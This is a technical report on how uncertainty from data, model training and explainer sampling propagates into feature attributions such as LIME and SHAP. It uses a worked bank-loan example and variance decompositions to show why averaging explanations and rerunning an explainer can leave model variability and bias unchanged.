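# Uncertainty in Model Explanations: How It Propagates and How It Relates to Robustness

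## Where uncertainty enters an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) builds tools that show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Its most common product is an attribution, which gives each input feature (an applicant's income, a pixel, a word) a number for its influence on the output. An explainer is the procedure that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation. Every attribution depends on a chain of steps called the explanation pipeline. Somebody collects data, a training algorithm fits a model to them, an explainer queries the model, and a summary reaches a reader. Any of these steps could have turned out differently. The sample could have included other customers, training could have produced another model, or the explainer could have used other random numbers. Yet most explainers report one value per feature, with no margin of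 error.

Take an invented bank. It has graded the repayment records of past borrowers from 0 to 100, and it uses a linear model to predict the grade of a new applicant from income and debt, both in thousands of euros:

grade = 48 + 0.5 × income − 1 × debt

A bank grades loan applicants on income and debt, and lends to anyone with a grade above 55. The average applicant earns 40 and owes 8, which gives a grade of 60. An applicant who earns 24 and owes 10 gets a grade of 50, so the bank refuses the loan. It explains in a letter that the grade is 10 points below average, 8 because of low income and 2 because of debt. Real credit models are rarely this simple, but two features are enough to show how the 8 is calculated and what could have made it a 7 or a 9.

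### The explainers

A gradient map records the slope of the output with respect to each feature, or how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such maps to highlight the areas of an image that are relevant to its class. In the bank example, the slopes are 0.5 and −1, so debt looks more influential per euro.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, so income gets 0.5 × 24 = +12 and debt gets −10. Income now ranks first with a positive sign, because the implied comparison is with an applicant who earns nothing. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same reversal with two investments and conclude that the two methods serve different purposes. Slopes indicate how to change an input to move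 the output, while the product indicates how much a feature contributed relative to a baseline.

Occlusion replaces a feature with a neutral value and records how far the output falls: f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced). *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by covering parts of an image. Ancona and colleagues proved that, on a linear model, occlusion with zero as the neutral value agrees exactly with gradient times input. Using the average applicant's values instead of zero changes the bank's attributions to −8 and −2. On images, the result also depends on the size of the covering patch. In one example from Ancona and colleagues, only the larger grey squares produced a map centred on the main subject.

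LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the model as a black box. It draws random variations of the input, runs the model on each, and weights each variation by its closeness to the original. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results, keeping only a few features, and the coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Because the variations are random, two runs on the same input can return different coefficients.

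Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players of a team. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them under the name SHAP. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known, and let M be the number of features. The value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

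where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how far the expected output shifts when feature i appears, and average over every possible order. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes this as occlusion with a much broader set of patterns. For a linear model with independent features the formula collapses to weight × (value − average), and 0.5 × (24 − 40) = −8 is the figure in the bank's letter. For other models the cost is a problem. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so software usually approximates the sum by sampling.

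For the same model and applicant, income has now received scores of 0.5, +12 and −8. All three are calculated correctly, but each rests on a different comparison. Gradient times input returns +12 on every run, so rerunning it would not show the applicant that another explainer gives −8.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind do not remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking how a coin will land and what the Swahili word "kichwa" means, with "head" and "tail" as the possible answers to both questions. A person might give even odds on both, but could remove only the uncertainty about the word, by checking a dictionary.

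Two applicants at the bank with identical incomes and debts may still repay differently, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. Doubt about whether the income weight should be 0.5 or 0.6 is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman split epistemic uncertainty into two parts. The first is the gap between the fitted model and the best model in its class, and it closes as data accumulate. The second is the possibility that the class itself is wrong, for instance that no straight line describes repayment. They call only the second "model uncertainty", a term other authors use more loosely.

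Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the setting. If the bank starts to record how long applicants have held their jobs, and this separates many of the good payers from the bad, some variation that looked like chance becomes predictable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra features tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model needs more data to fit. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

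Both terms were developed for predictions and need some care when applied to explanations. Noise in repayment affects the bank's attribution only through the estimated weights, because the attribution contains no repayment outcome. Suppose that grades scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 20 points, that incomes have a standard deviation of 15, and that income and debt are uncorrelated. Least squares on 400 borrowers then estimates the income weight with a standard error of about 20 / (15 × √400) = 0.067. The applicant's income is 16 below average, so the attribution of −8 has a standard error of about 1.1. With 1,600 borrowers it would be about 0.5. Aleatoric noise in the outcome therefore produces epistemic uncertainty in the explanation, and more data reduce that uncertainty but not the scatter of individual repayments.

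If the error in the applicant's stated income has a standard deviation of 2, the resulting error in the attribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Checking a payslip would help reduce this error, but adding data on more past borrowers would not. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) separates these sources of uncertainty by writing an explanation as e_θ(x, f), a function of the input x, the model f and the explainer's settings θ. The paper uses random changes to the model's weights to approximate epistemic uncertainty, and noise added to the input to capture aspects of aleatoric uncertainty.

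### What each stage adds

*Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026) surveys XAI methods that take uncertainty into account and sorts the technical sources of uncertainty by stage. The first four columns below follow the survey's table, and the last applies it to the bank.

| Origin | What it includes | Type | Remedy in the survey | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic variability of the data | Real-world randomness, measurement error | Aleatoric | None | Equal applicants repay differently; incomes are misstated |
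| Data sampling | Design of the training, validation and test sets | Epistemic | Better sampling; a separate calibration set | Another 400 borrowers would give another income weight |
| Model specification | Algorithm, architecture, training settings | Epistemic | Well-calibrated models; calibration after training | A straight line may be the wrong shape |
| After the model | The explainer | Epistemic | Robust and stable explainers | LIME's random draws; the choice of baseline |

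Correcting a model's predictions does not necessarily correct its explanations. Calibration adjusts a model's outputs until they match observed frequencies. If the bank found its grades too optimistic and rescaled them all, the contributions of income and debt would change by the same factor, so any error in their ratio would remain. Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* that better data cannot resolve misspecification and that the modeller has to change the class of model.

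The explainer's row combines uncertainty from LIME's random draws with uncertainty from its settings. More queries to the model can average out the random draws, but they don't correct a poor setting. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) tests LIME on synthetic data in which a decision tree divides the inputs into regions and different features matter in each. LIME was run 100 times on a point from each region. With the default sampling width, it mostly selected the features that the tree uses to draw its boundaries, and in several regions these hid the features that mattered locally. For one such point, LIME found the three relevant features when the width was cut to a tenth. A hundred runs at the default width would mostly have agreed with one another and been wrong about that region. Such an error is a bias. It stays the same on every rerun, so it never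 shows up as spread, and more draws do not reduce it. A better setting might reduce it, if the user has some way of knowing which setting is better.

The survey's table stops at the explainer and leaves out the person who reads the explanation. *A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of uncertainty: the data, the model, the explanation method and the human. The human source includes what a loan officer does not know about the task, the data or the model, as well as attitudes to risk and habits of interpretation. Training can reduce the gaps in knowledge, but it is less clear that anything reduces the rest. The taxonomy has 38 sub-dimensions, and its developers call it preliminary because they had completed three of five planned rounds of work.

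How much the middle rows of the table matter depends on what the explanation is meant to describe. The refused applicant may only want to know why this bank's model produced a 50. In that case, anyone with access to the model can read off the weight of 0.5, and it doesn't matter that another sample of borrowers would have given 0.6. The explanation should be judged here by its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model actually computes. But if a regulator wants to know whether low income is really associated with poor repayment, the explanation should include the sampling error of about 1.1 points. Förster and colleagues note that when a model extrapolates beyond its data, an attribution may accurately reflect the model's internal logic and still misdescribe the world.

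### Uncertain explanations and explanations of uncertainty

Two tasks in this literature have nearly the same name, but *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) treats them as separate problems. The first is to measure how uncertain an explanation is. For example, the contribution of income might be −8, give or take 1. This means describing the explanation distribution, the spread of explanations for one input when the uncertain parts of the pipeline vary. The second is to explain why a prediction is uncertain. For example, an applicant's grade could be anywhere from 10 to 90, perhaps because few past borrowers resembled this applicant. ConformaDecompose, a method that Meltem Aksoy presented at a 2026 conference, addresses the second task. According to RC Trust's *When calibration makes uncertainty look larger*, it shows how much of a prediction interval's width comes from calibration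 data that lump dissimilar cases together.

The uncertainty of a prediction can differ greatly from the uncertainty of its explanation. With a million borrowers, the bank would know its income weight almost perfectly, so the attribution would be nearly exact, even though individual grades would still scatter by 20 points. Conversely, if income and rent rise and fall together, a model that relies on income and a model that relies on rent can make the same confident prediction but give opposite explanations. The rest of this report discusses the uncertainty of the explanation.

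The distinction affects how to read the survey's main finding. Löfström and colleagues searched IEEE Xplore and Web of Science on 5 April 2025. They started from 184 papers, read 79 in full after screening and following up references, and coded 46. Ten of the 46 don't make clear which type of uncertainty they study. The researchers found that existing metrics rarely capture how uncertainty propagates from model to explanation, and they mention wrongful loan denials as one possible consequence of poorly calibrated uncertainty. But they say they focused mainly on work that explains a model's confidence in its predictions, and they left out preprints, in a field that moves quickly. The shortage of propagation metrics they found is therefore partly a result of how they selected the papers.

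However, Förster and colleagues found similar evidence when they searched different libraries and a dozen leading journals and conferences. They narrowed 923 papers to 52, added 40 more by following citations backward and forward, and found that researchers had mostly studied the four sources in isolation. They describe the pathways from data to model to explanation to reader as "theoretically underspecified". The gap looks real, although neither review shows exactly how large it is.

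Löfström and colleagues respond by calling for unified evaluation principles that link the propagation of uncertainty, robustness (how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly) and human decision-making. In their survey, they neither derive such a link nor test one experimentally. The question to examine is whether any general principle supports assuming that an explanation with wide error bars is also fragile, so that a single measurement could serve for both uncertainty and robustness. Answering it first requires an account of how the uncertainties from the separate stages add up.

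## How uncertainties from different stages combine

When several steps of the explanation pipeline are uncertain, the explanation is a random quantity and should be described by a distribution rather than a single value. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines this explanation distribution through a sampling procedure that keeps the input fixed. Each repetition draws a model from a distribution over plausible models, which can be a set of separately trained networks. It also draws the explainer's random state, meaning all the random numbers the explainer will use, and then computes and records the explanation. The recorded explanations are a sample from the explanation distribution. Occlusion has no internal randomness, so it needs only the draw of a model.

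*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) had already computed the mean and standard deviation of gradient explanations across several networks, or across repeated random passes through one network. Chen and colleagues keep the whole distribution, so a user can also find how often an attribution exceeds some threshold, or which features have similar attributions in nearly all the models.

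In symbols, let θ be the model's parameters, ξ the explainer's random state, and τ(θ, ξ) the explanation they produce for the input. For any set A of explanations,

Q(A) = Pr[τ(θ, ξ) ∈ A].

The probability of an explanation in A is the total probability of all the models and random states that lead to one. Q is called the push-forward of their probability distribution, because the explainer maps them to explanations. In the bank example, the applicant's income attribution is −16 times the income weight, and data from 400 borrowers give an estimated weight of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.067. An attribution below −9 requires a weight above 0.5625. If the plausible weights follow a bell curve, about 17% of them are that large, so the explanation distribution has about 17% of its probability below −9. Nobody can work backwards from explanations to weights like this in a neural network, but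 sampling doesn't require it, because it only runs from models to explanations.

### Model variability and explainer variability

Take one feature and let R be its attribution on a random run. Let m(θ) be its average attribution over the explainer's random states for one fixed model, and let μ be the average over models as well. Then

R − μ = [R − m(θ)] + [m(θ) − μ].

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance of R on the left. On the right it gives the averages of the two squared brackets, plus twice the average of their product. For any one model, m(θ) − μ is a constant and R − m(θ) averages to zero, so the product averages to zero too. What remains is the law of total variance:

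Var(R) = Var[m(θ)] + E[Var(R | θ)].

Here E means an average over models, and Var(R | θ) is the variance across runs on one model. The model variability, Var[m(θ)], comes from differences between plausible models. The explainer variability, E[Var(R | θ)], comes from the explainer's random draws on a fixed model.

Suppose that three models are equally plausible, that their mean attributions for some feature are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and that the explainer scatters around each mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. The overall mean is 0.4, so the model variability is (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) / 3 = 0.0267. The explainer variability is 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 0.0367, of which the models account for 73%. Its square root, the overall standard deviation, is 0.19. (Adding the standard deviations instead of the variances would give 0.26, which is too much.)

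Averaging 100 explainer runs on each model reduces the explainer variability to 0.01 / 100 = 0.0001 but leaves the model variability at 0.0267. The overall standard deviation drops from 0.19 to 0.16, and further runs would barely reduce it. Someone who had only the third model could average 100 runs, obtain a standard error of 0.01, and report an attribution of 0.6 ± 0.02, even though two equally plausible models give 0.4 and 0.2.

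### Separating the two parts

If a user trains three models, runs LIME once on each, and gets 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the spread could come almost entirely from differences between the models or almost entirely from noise in LIME. The user cannot tell which from these three numbers. Chen and colleagues ran LIME once per sampled network in their experiments, and they note that this estimates the total variability but cannot separate its two components.

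A nested design can. It uses K models and runs the explainer N times on each. The variance among the N runs on a model, averaged over models, estimates the explainer variability. The obvious estimate of the model variability is the variance of the K per-model averages, but it comes out too large, because each average still contains some of the explainer's noise. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, study the same problem for computer simulations and prove that the expected excess is

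(total variance − model variability) / N.

When N = 1, the excess equals the full explainer variability, so the estimate equals the total variance. In the three-model example, the estimate averages 0.0367 with one run per model and 0.0277 with ten, while the correct value is 0.0267. Dividing the estimated explainer variability by N and subtracting the result removes the excess, but estimating that variability requires at least two runs on the same model.

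Two explainer runs per model are enough to estimate model variability. The runs have independent explainer noise and share only the model, so their covariance across many models equals the model variability. *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (2016) gives corrected, unbiased estimators of this kind.

Zhang and Chen also work out how to divide a fixed number of runs between models and repeated runs per model when no correction is made. The number of models should grow with the two-thirds power of the total number of runs, and the number of runs per model with the one-third power. For 1,000 runs and a spread like that of the three-model example, their formula gives about 121 models with 8 runs each. The formula assumes that every run takes the same amount of computation, but training another network usually takes far more than running LIME again,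 which favors using fewer models. However, using fewer models makes the variance estimate less precise. With five draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 70% of the variance itself.

Published measurements differ on whether explanations vary more between runs on one model or between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, and found a variance of 0.007 between runs on one model and 0.145 between models. TreeSHAP, which calculates SHAP values for tree models without sampling, gave identical results in ten runs. The paper compares tree models with linear ones, so the 0.145 may partly reflect differences between families of models, and a bank that uses only one family might see less variance between its models.

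*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varied the random seed of the model with the explainer's seed fixed, and then did the reverse. Changing the model's seed generally caused more disagreement on two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, while changing the explainer's seed caused more on two larger ones, ACS Income and GMSC. This would be expected if more data reduce the variation between models but not the explainer's sampling noise. However, fixing one seed at a time does not yield exactly the two variances above. The same explainer draws may raise an attribution for one model and lower it for another, and when the explainer's seed is fixed, this interaction is counted as disagreement between models.

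Some studies need only one of the two parts. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests whether binning numerical features changes SHAP and LIME explanations more than changing the explainer's seed does. It keeps the model's seed fixed, so its noise floor includes only explainer variability. An effect above that floor could still be smaller than the difference between the explanations of two equally good models.

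For longer pipelines, the law applies repeatedly. If D is the training data, then

Var(R) = Var(E[R | D]) + E[Var(E[R | D, θ] | D)] + E[Var(R | D, θ)],

which separates the choice of data, the randomness of training on given data, and the explainer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) goes further and divides the variance of scores for automatically generated explanations of language models' internals among five sources. For the model Pythia-160M and a score called simulation, random draws contributed 50% of the variance, the text corpus 38% and the explainer only 5%. For another model, Apertus-8B, and a score called fuzzing, paraphrasing contributed 57%, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 80%. The shares therefore belong to one model and one score, and nobody should carry them over to another pipeline.

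### When the variances do not simply add

At the bank, the error of about 1.1 points from the estimated weight is independent of the error of 1 point from the misstated income, so the bank can add their variances. The combined standard deviation is about 1.5 points.

Stages often do have something in common. Suppose that a later step in the three-model example adds −0.1, 0 or +0.1 to the mean attribution, each equally often. On its own this step has a variance of 0.0067. If it is independent of the model, the variances add up to 0.0333. But if the step always raises the highest attribution and lowers the lowest, the results are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, with a variance of 0.06. If it does the opposite, they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the variance is only 0.0067. The general formula for two added quantities is

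Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to err in the same direction. Studying each stage in isolation, as Förster and colleagues found most researchers do, leaves the covariance unknown. (The law of total variance still holds for dependent stages, as long as the calculation pairs each model with the explainer draws that would really accompany it.)

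Dependence often arises because the explainer reuses the training data. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) examines this for partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. The estimated curve matches the model's true curve on average when it is computed on fresh data, but this is not guaranteed on training data, because the model was fitted to the same records that the explainer averages over. In the paper's simulations, the resulting bias was negligible, and having a larger sample for training and explaining mattered more.

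Their study also used a nested design, training 30 models on separate samples and redrawing the explanation data 30 times for each. For an overfitted model of boosted decision trees, the variance of one feature's curve was 0.112 on validation data, of which redrawing the explanation data contributed 0.015. They calculated the model's contribution by subtracting the variance due to redrawing from the total. This method can fail. For accumulated local effects, a related type of plot, the estimated variance from redrawing sometimes exceeded the estimated total, so they left the model's contribution blank.

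Few users can collect 30 fresh training sets, so most refit on overlapping samples from one dataset, and those refits are not independent. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025), which adds imputation of missing values as a further stage, discusses a correction to the variance across refits. The correction improves the estimate, but it is valid only under strong assumptions that real applications often violate.

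Biases combine by a different rule. Suppose that a recording error raises the attribution by 0.1 in all three models and that a poor baseline raises it by another 0.1. The models now average 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Every value is 0.2 too high, and the variance is still 0.0267. Biases add with their signs, so they can also cancel, and neither outcome changes the spread. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the correct value, contains both:

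mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Heiß and colleagues report a case in which nearly all the error is bias. They generated data from a known function of two strongly correlated features and trained well-tuned boosted trees on samples of 1,250. The first feature's partial dependence curve, estimated on validation data, had a mean squared error of 0.3008 but a variance of only 0.0123. The bias was about 0.54, nearly five times the standard deviation of 0.11. Training on samples of 10,000 made the curve more accurate, but its error bars shrank faster than its error. The standard deviation fell to 0.065 and the bias to 0.42, more than six times as large.

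### How far a sample can be from the ideal distribution

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a summary computed from S sampled explanations. Let P be the ideal explanation distribution, which would result from the exact posterior (the distribution over models that Bayesian inference derives from the training data and prior assumptions). Let Q be the distribution that results from whatever approximation the user can afford. With probability at least 1 − δ,

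error ≤ W₁(P, Q) + D √(ln(2/δ) / (2S)).

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move probability to turn Q into P. D is the largest possible distance between two explanations. The bound covers averages of any bounded quantity that changes no faster than the explanation, such as one feature's attribution. The distance between the sample average and the mean under P is at most the distance from the sample average to the mean under Q plus the distance between the two means. The first distance arises because S is finite, and a standard inequality limits it to the square-root expression. The second is at most W₁.

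More sampling reduces only the finite-sample error. Suppose the exact posterior contained a fourth model, as plausible as the other three, with an attribution of 1.0. The correct mean would be 0.55. If a user's approximation misses that model, their estimate will converge on 0.4, and the gap of 0.15 will remain after a million runs. W₁ is exactly 0.15 here, but calculating it requires the exact posterior, which users rarely have in practice. Chen and colleagues instead show what can make W₁ large. One part is the error in the model's parameters multiplied by how fast the explanation responds to them. Another part comes from cases where this local rule fails, for instance because a small parameter change switches some of the network's units on or off and the explanation jumps.

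At 95% confidence, the bound on the finite-sample error of an attribution between 0 and 1 is 0.61 with five sampled models, 0.30 with 20 and 0.14 with 100. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 738 models. A related bound covers every point of an averaged attribution map at once. For a map with 640 points and five models, it is about 1.01, which is larger than the entire range and so guarantees nothing. Actual errors may be much smaller than these worst-case figures. The bounds don't cover variances, quantiles or measures of overlap with a known correct region. They also cover only the difference between Q and the ideal posterior, so they don't account for bias from a wrong class of models, such as the bias in the boosted-tree curves.

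### Averaging explanations and averaging models

The mean of an explanation distribution is the average of the individual models' explanations. For some explainers, averaging the models' predictions and explaining the result gives the same answer. One example is occlusion applied to class probabilities, as in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026). The two methods agree because the average of the models' drops in probability equals the drop in their average probability, provided the drops keep their signs when averaged.

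When LIME selects features, the average of the models' explanations may no longer equal the explanation of the averaged model. Suppose that model A gives income a strength of 3, rent 0 and debt 2, and that model B gives income 0, rent 3 and debt 2. An explainer that reports only the strongest feature returns income for A and rent for B, so the average of these explanations is 1.5 for income, 1.5 for rent and 0 for debt. The averaged model has strengths of 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so the explainer returns only debt. Both results are calculated correctly, but they have no feature in common. If the bank decides loans with the averaged prediction, the explanation of the averaged model is the faithful one. The averaged explanation describes what the separate models tend to rely on.

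Averaging the parameters of neural networks can give a different slope from averaging their slopes. For example, the functions 1 × (1 × x) and (−1) × (−1 × x) both equal x, so each has a slope of 1. Averaging their parameters gives 0 × (0 × x), which has a slope of 0.

### An experiment on power disturbances

Chen and colleagues tested averaged explanations on a task where the correct region is known. They generated ten-cycle voltage recordings and logged where each disturbance was placed. The 15 kinds of disturbance included sags (temporary drops in voltage), swells (temporary rises) and short spikes. They trained small convolutional networks on 12,960 recordings and evaluated explanations on 7,500 others in five test splits. The ensemble had five networks that differed only in the random seeds for their starting parameters and the order of the training data. They explained each network's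 predictions by occlusion, covering 60 of a recording's 640 points at a time and measuring the change in the probability of the correct class.

The score compares a map's most relevant points with the points where the disturbance really is, using the same number of each. It is the number of points in both sets divided by the number in either. In eight classes the disturbance fills almost the whole recording and practically every method scored 0.997, so the informative comparison is on the other seven. On those, a single network scored 0.2565 on average, and the ensemble's mean map scored 0.2985. For a single recording, these scores would mean that about 41% and 46% of the selected points lie inside the disturbance.

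| Disturbance | Single network | Mean of five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Swell | 0.618 | 0.773 |
| Impulsive transient | 0.005 | 0.104 |
| Sag | 0.291 | 0.364 |
| Spike | 0.106 | 0.123 |
| Notch | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Interruption | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Oscillatory transient | 0.654 | 0.601 |

Swells account for more than half of the average gain, and two classes got worse. The gain appeared in all five test splits, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.035 to 0.049. That interval reflects the choice of test recordings, but not how much the gain would vary with five other networks, because the ensemble used the same five seeds throughout. The framework is meant to capture that model variability.

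Not every way of sampling models helped. The researchers also drew 20 samples each with Laplace approximation and Monte Carlo dropout, two ways to obtain a distribution over models with less computation. Averaging the published scores for the seven classes gives 0.257 and 0.252, about the same as the single network. Averaging more maps was not enough, and the benefit seems to depend on differences between separately trained networks.

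The choice of score also matters. The share of total relevance that falls inside the disturbance, a measure that accounts for the size of each attribution, fell from 0.1730 for the single network to 0.1471 for the ensemble's mean map. Replacing the mean with the 5% quantile, which with five networks is close to the lowest value at each point, raised this share to 0.1930 but lowered the overlap to 0.2727. A low quantile keeps relevance only where all the networks agree, and they tend to disagree near the start and end of a disturbance. Both scores measure agreement with the physical event, not faithfulness. A network may recognise a sag from points outside it, and a faithful map would then score badly.

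For interruptions, the most useful map showed the standard deviation across the five networks divided by their mean relevance at each point. Its overlap was 0.332, about three times the mean map's 0.105, because the networks disagreed most near the edges of the interruption.

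## Uncertainty from the explainer's own sampling

When LIME or a sampled Shapley method runs repeatedly on one fixed model and one input, all of the spread in the explanations is explainer variability, one of the two terms in the law of total variance. The size of this variability depends on the model as well as on the number of draws.

### Where the randomness enters LIME

LIME is random only in its first step, when it generates variations of the input. For an image, it divides the picture into patches and gives each patch a 50% chance of being kept in a variation. For a table, it draws the numerical features from a normal distribution. After that, a fixed model always gives the same output for the same variation, and formulas determine the closeness weights and the linear fit.

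Suppose the bank's grade rises by 0.5 points per thousand euros of income up to 30 thousand and then stays flat, and LIME weights all variations equally. A run that draws incomes of 20, 24 and 28 thousand gives a slope of 0.5. A run that draws 20, 24 and 36 thousand gives a slope of 0.30, because 36 thousand lies on the flat part. With the bank's original straight line, both runs would give 0.5. Apart from the effect of a small penalty that LIME adds to the fit, the draws affect the slope only to the extent that the model departs from a straight line.

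Real runs use many more variations, but often still too few. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) explained why the image network Inception V3 had classified a photograph as a Bernese mountain dog. Their hardware could process only about 100 variations in the 20 seconds allowed, and three such runs highlighted noticeably different patches. They also repeated LIME 200 times on house-price data and found that the feature rankings agreed poorly across runs when each run used fewer than about 200 variations.

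### Sampled Shapley values and wrong rankings

Instead of averaging over every possible order of revealing the features, the permutation estimator of a Shapley value averages over n random orders:

φ̂ᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(Sₖ ∪ {i}) − v(Sₖ)],

where Sₖ is the set of features that come before feature i in the k-th order. The estimate is correct on average. If the contributions in the brackets have a standard deviation of σ, its standard error is σ/√n, and the user can estimate σ from the same draws. On the bank's linear model σ is zero, because revealing income shifts the expected grade by −8 whatever is already known.

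Now suppose the bank switches to a neural network that predicts the probability of repayment, and each feature's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 random orders, the standard error is 0.3/√100 = 0.03. Suppose also that the true Shapley value is 0.10 for income and 0.08 for job tenure, and that the bank estimates each from a separate set of 100 orders, so the errors are independent. The true difference is 0.02, but the estimated difference has a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042. The estimated difference would be negative in about 32% of runs, and the bank would then tell the applicant that job tenure matters more than income.

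Making each error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many orders, or 10,000 per feature. The ranking would then be wrong in about one run in a million. Reducing the risk to 5% takes about 1,200 orders per feature, but if the two values were only 0.002 apart, it would take about 120,000. The number of orders needed for a reliable ranking depends mostly on how close the features' values are, which nobody knows in advance.

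Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, handle this by testing the ranking itself. Their test checks whether the top feature really exceeds all the others, accounting for its selection as the feature with the highest estimate. They also describe procedures that keep sampling until the top K features pass. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch and stopping at the first good result would give too many false successes, so one of the procedures uses a sequential test designed for repeated checking. The tests assume independent errors. KernelSHAP's errors aren't quite independent, but in their experiments the tests were still valid and somewhat conservative.

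Using each random order for all features at once saves queries but makes the errors dependent. Suppose income and job tenure interact only with each other, so that income contributes −0.2 when it comes before tenure and 0.4 when it comes after. Its average is 0.10 and its standard deviation is 0.3, as before. But whichever feature comes second is credited with the interaction, so an order that overstates income understates tenure by the same amount. The standard error of the difference rises to 0.06, and the chance of a wrong ranking to about 37%.

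Running every order in reverse as well removes this error. Income then comes once before tenure and once after, and −0.2 and 0.4 average to 0.10. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that a single order and its reverse give exact Shapley values for any model without interactions among three or more features. This result was already in the SHAP software manual, but Mayer and Wüthrich could find no published proof.

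In one example, two features interact only with each other, and three others have complicated interactions among themselves. Sampling one feature order and its reverse gave the exact attributions for the first two features. For the other three, it gave −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34, while the correct values are −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, so the last two were ranked the wrong way round. Both sets of three add up to 0.27, so checking that the attributions add up to the right total would not have exposed the error.

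Sampling also adds noise to each contribution, because the expected output for a partly known input is usually estimated by averaging over sampled values of the missing features. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) separates this noise from that caused by the random choice of orders when estimating Shapley effects, which describe a whole model's sensitivity to each input. It estimates each contribution several times per order, then gives one error range for the first source alone and another for both.

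### Error estimates for KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP gets all the Shapley values at once from a weighted regression. It draws random subsets of features, computes the expected output for each, and fits a linear function to the results. If it used every subset, the coefficients would equal the Shapley values.

The original method gave no error estimate and no guidance on how many subsets to draw. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, supplied both. Their method also computes separate estimates from small batches of m subsets while the main run continues to n, and scales down the variance between the batches:

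variance with n subsets ≈ (m/n) × variance with m subsets.

If estimates from batches of 500 have a standard deviation of 0.02, an estimate from a run of 50,000 should have one of about 0.002. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation falls below some fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest Shapley values. The same scaling forecasts the total number of subsets needed. In their tests, the forecasts were somewhat too high early in a run and improved later. The stopping rule doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If the gap is 0.5, the 1% threshold allows a standard deviation of 0.005, so two features that differ by 0.002 could still easily swap places.

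Covert and Lee also built a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP. On four datasets, it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many subsets as the ordinary version to reach the same accuracy, so the ordinary version's negligible bias was well worth accepting. Pairing each subset with its complement (the features it leaves out) cut the number of subsets needed by a factor of about nine on average.

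The scaling rule for ordinary KernelSHAP had only experimental support until Mayer and Wüthrich proved it for large samples and derived the constants. In an example with four features, their formula closely matched the spread of 1,000 repeated runs, even with only 256 subsets per run. They also compared the paired versions of KernelSHAP and the permutation estimator on a model with ten features. The permutation estimator was more precise per draw but less precise per model evaluation, since each of its paired draws takes 20 evaluations, compared with two for KernelSHAP.

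*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) reduces the error for a given number of queries by changing which subsets KernelSHAP draws. The method, Leverage SHAP, halved the error on average. It also guarantees, for finite samples, that the estimates fit the regression almost as well as the true values do, which is weaker than guaranteeing that each attribution is close to its true value.

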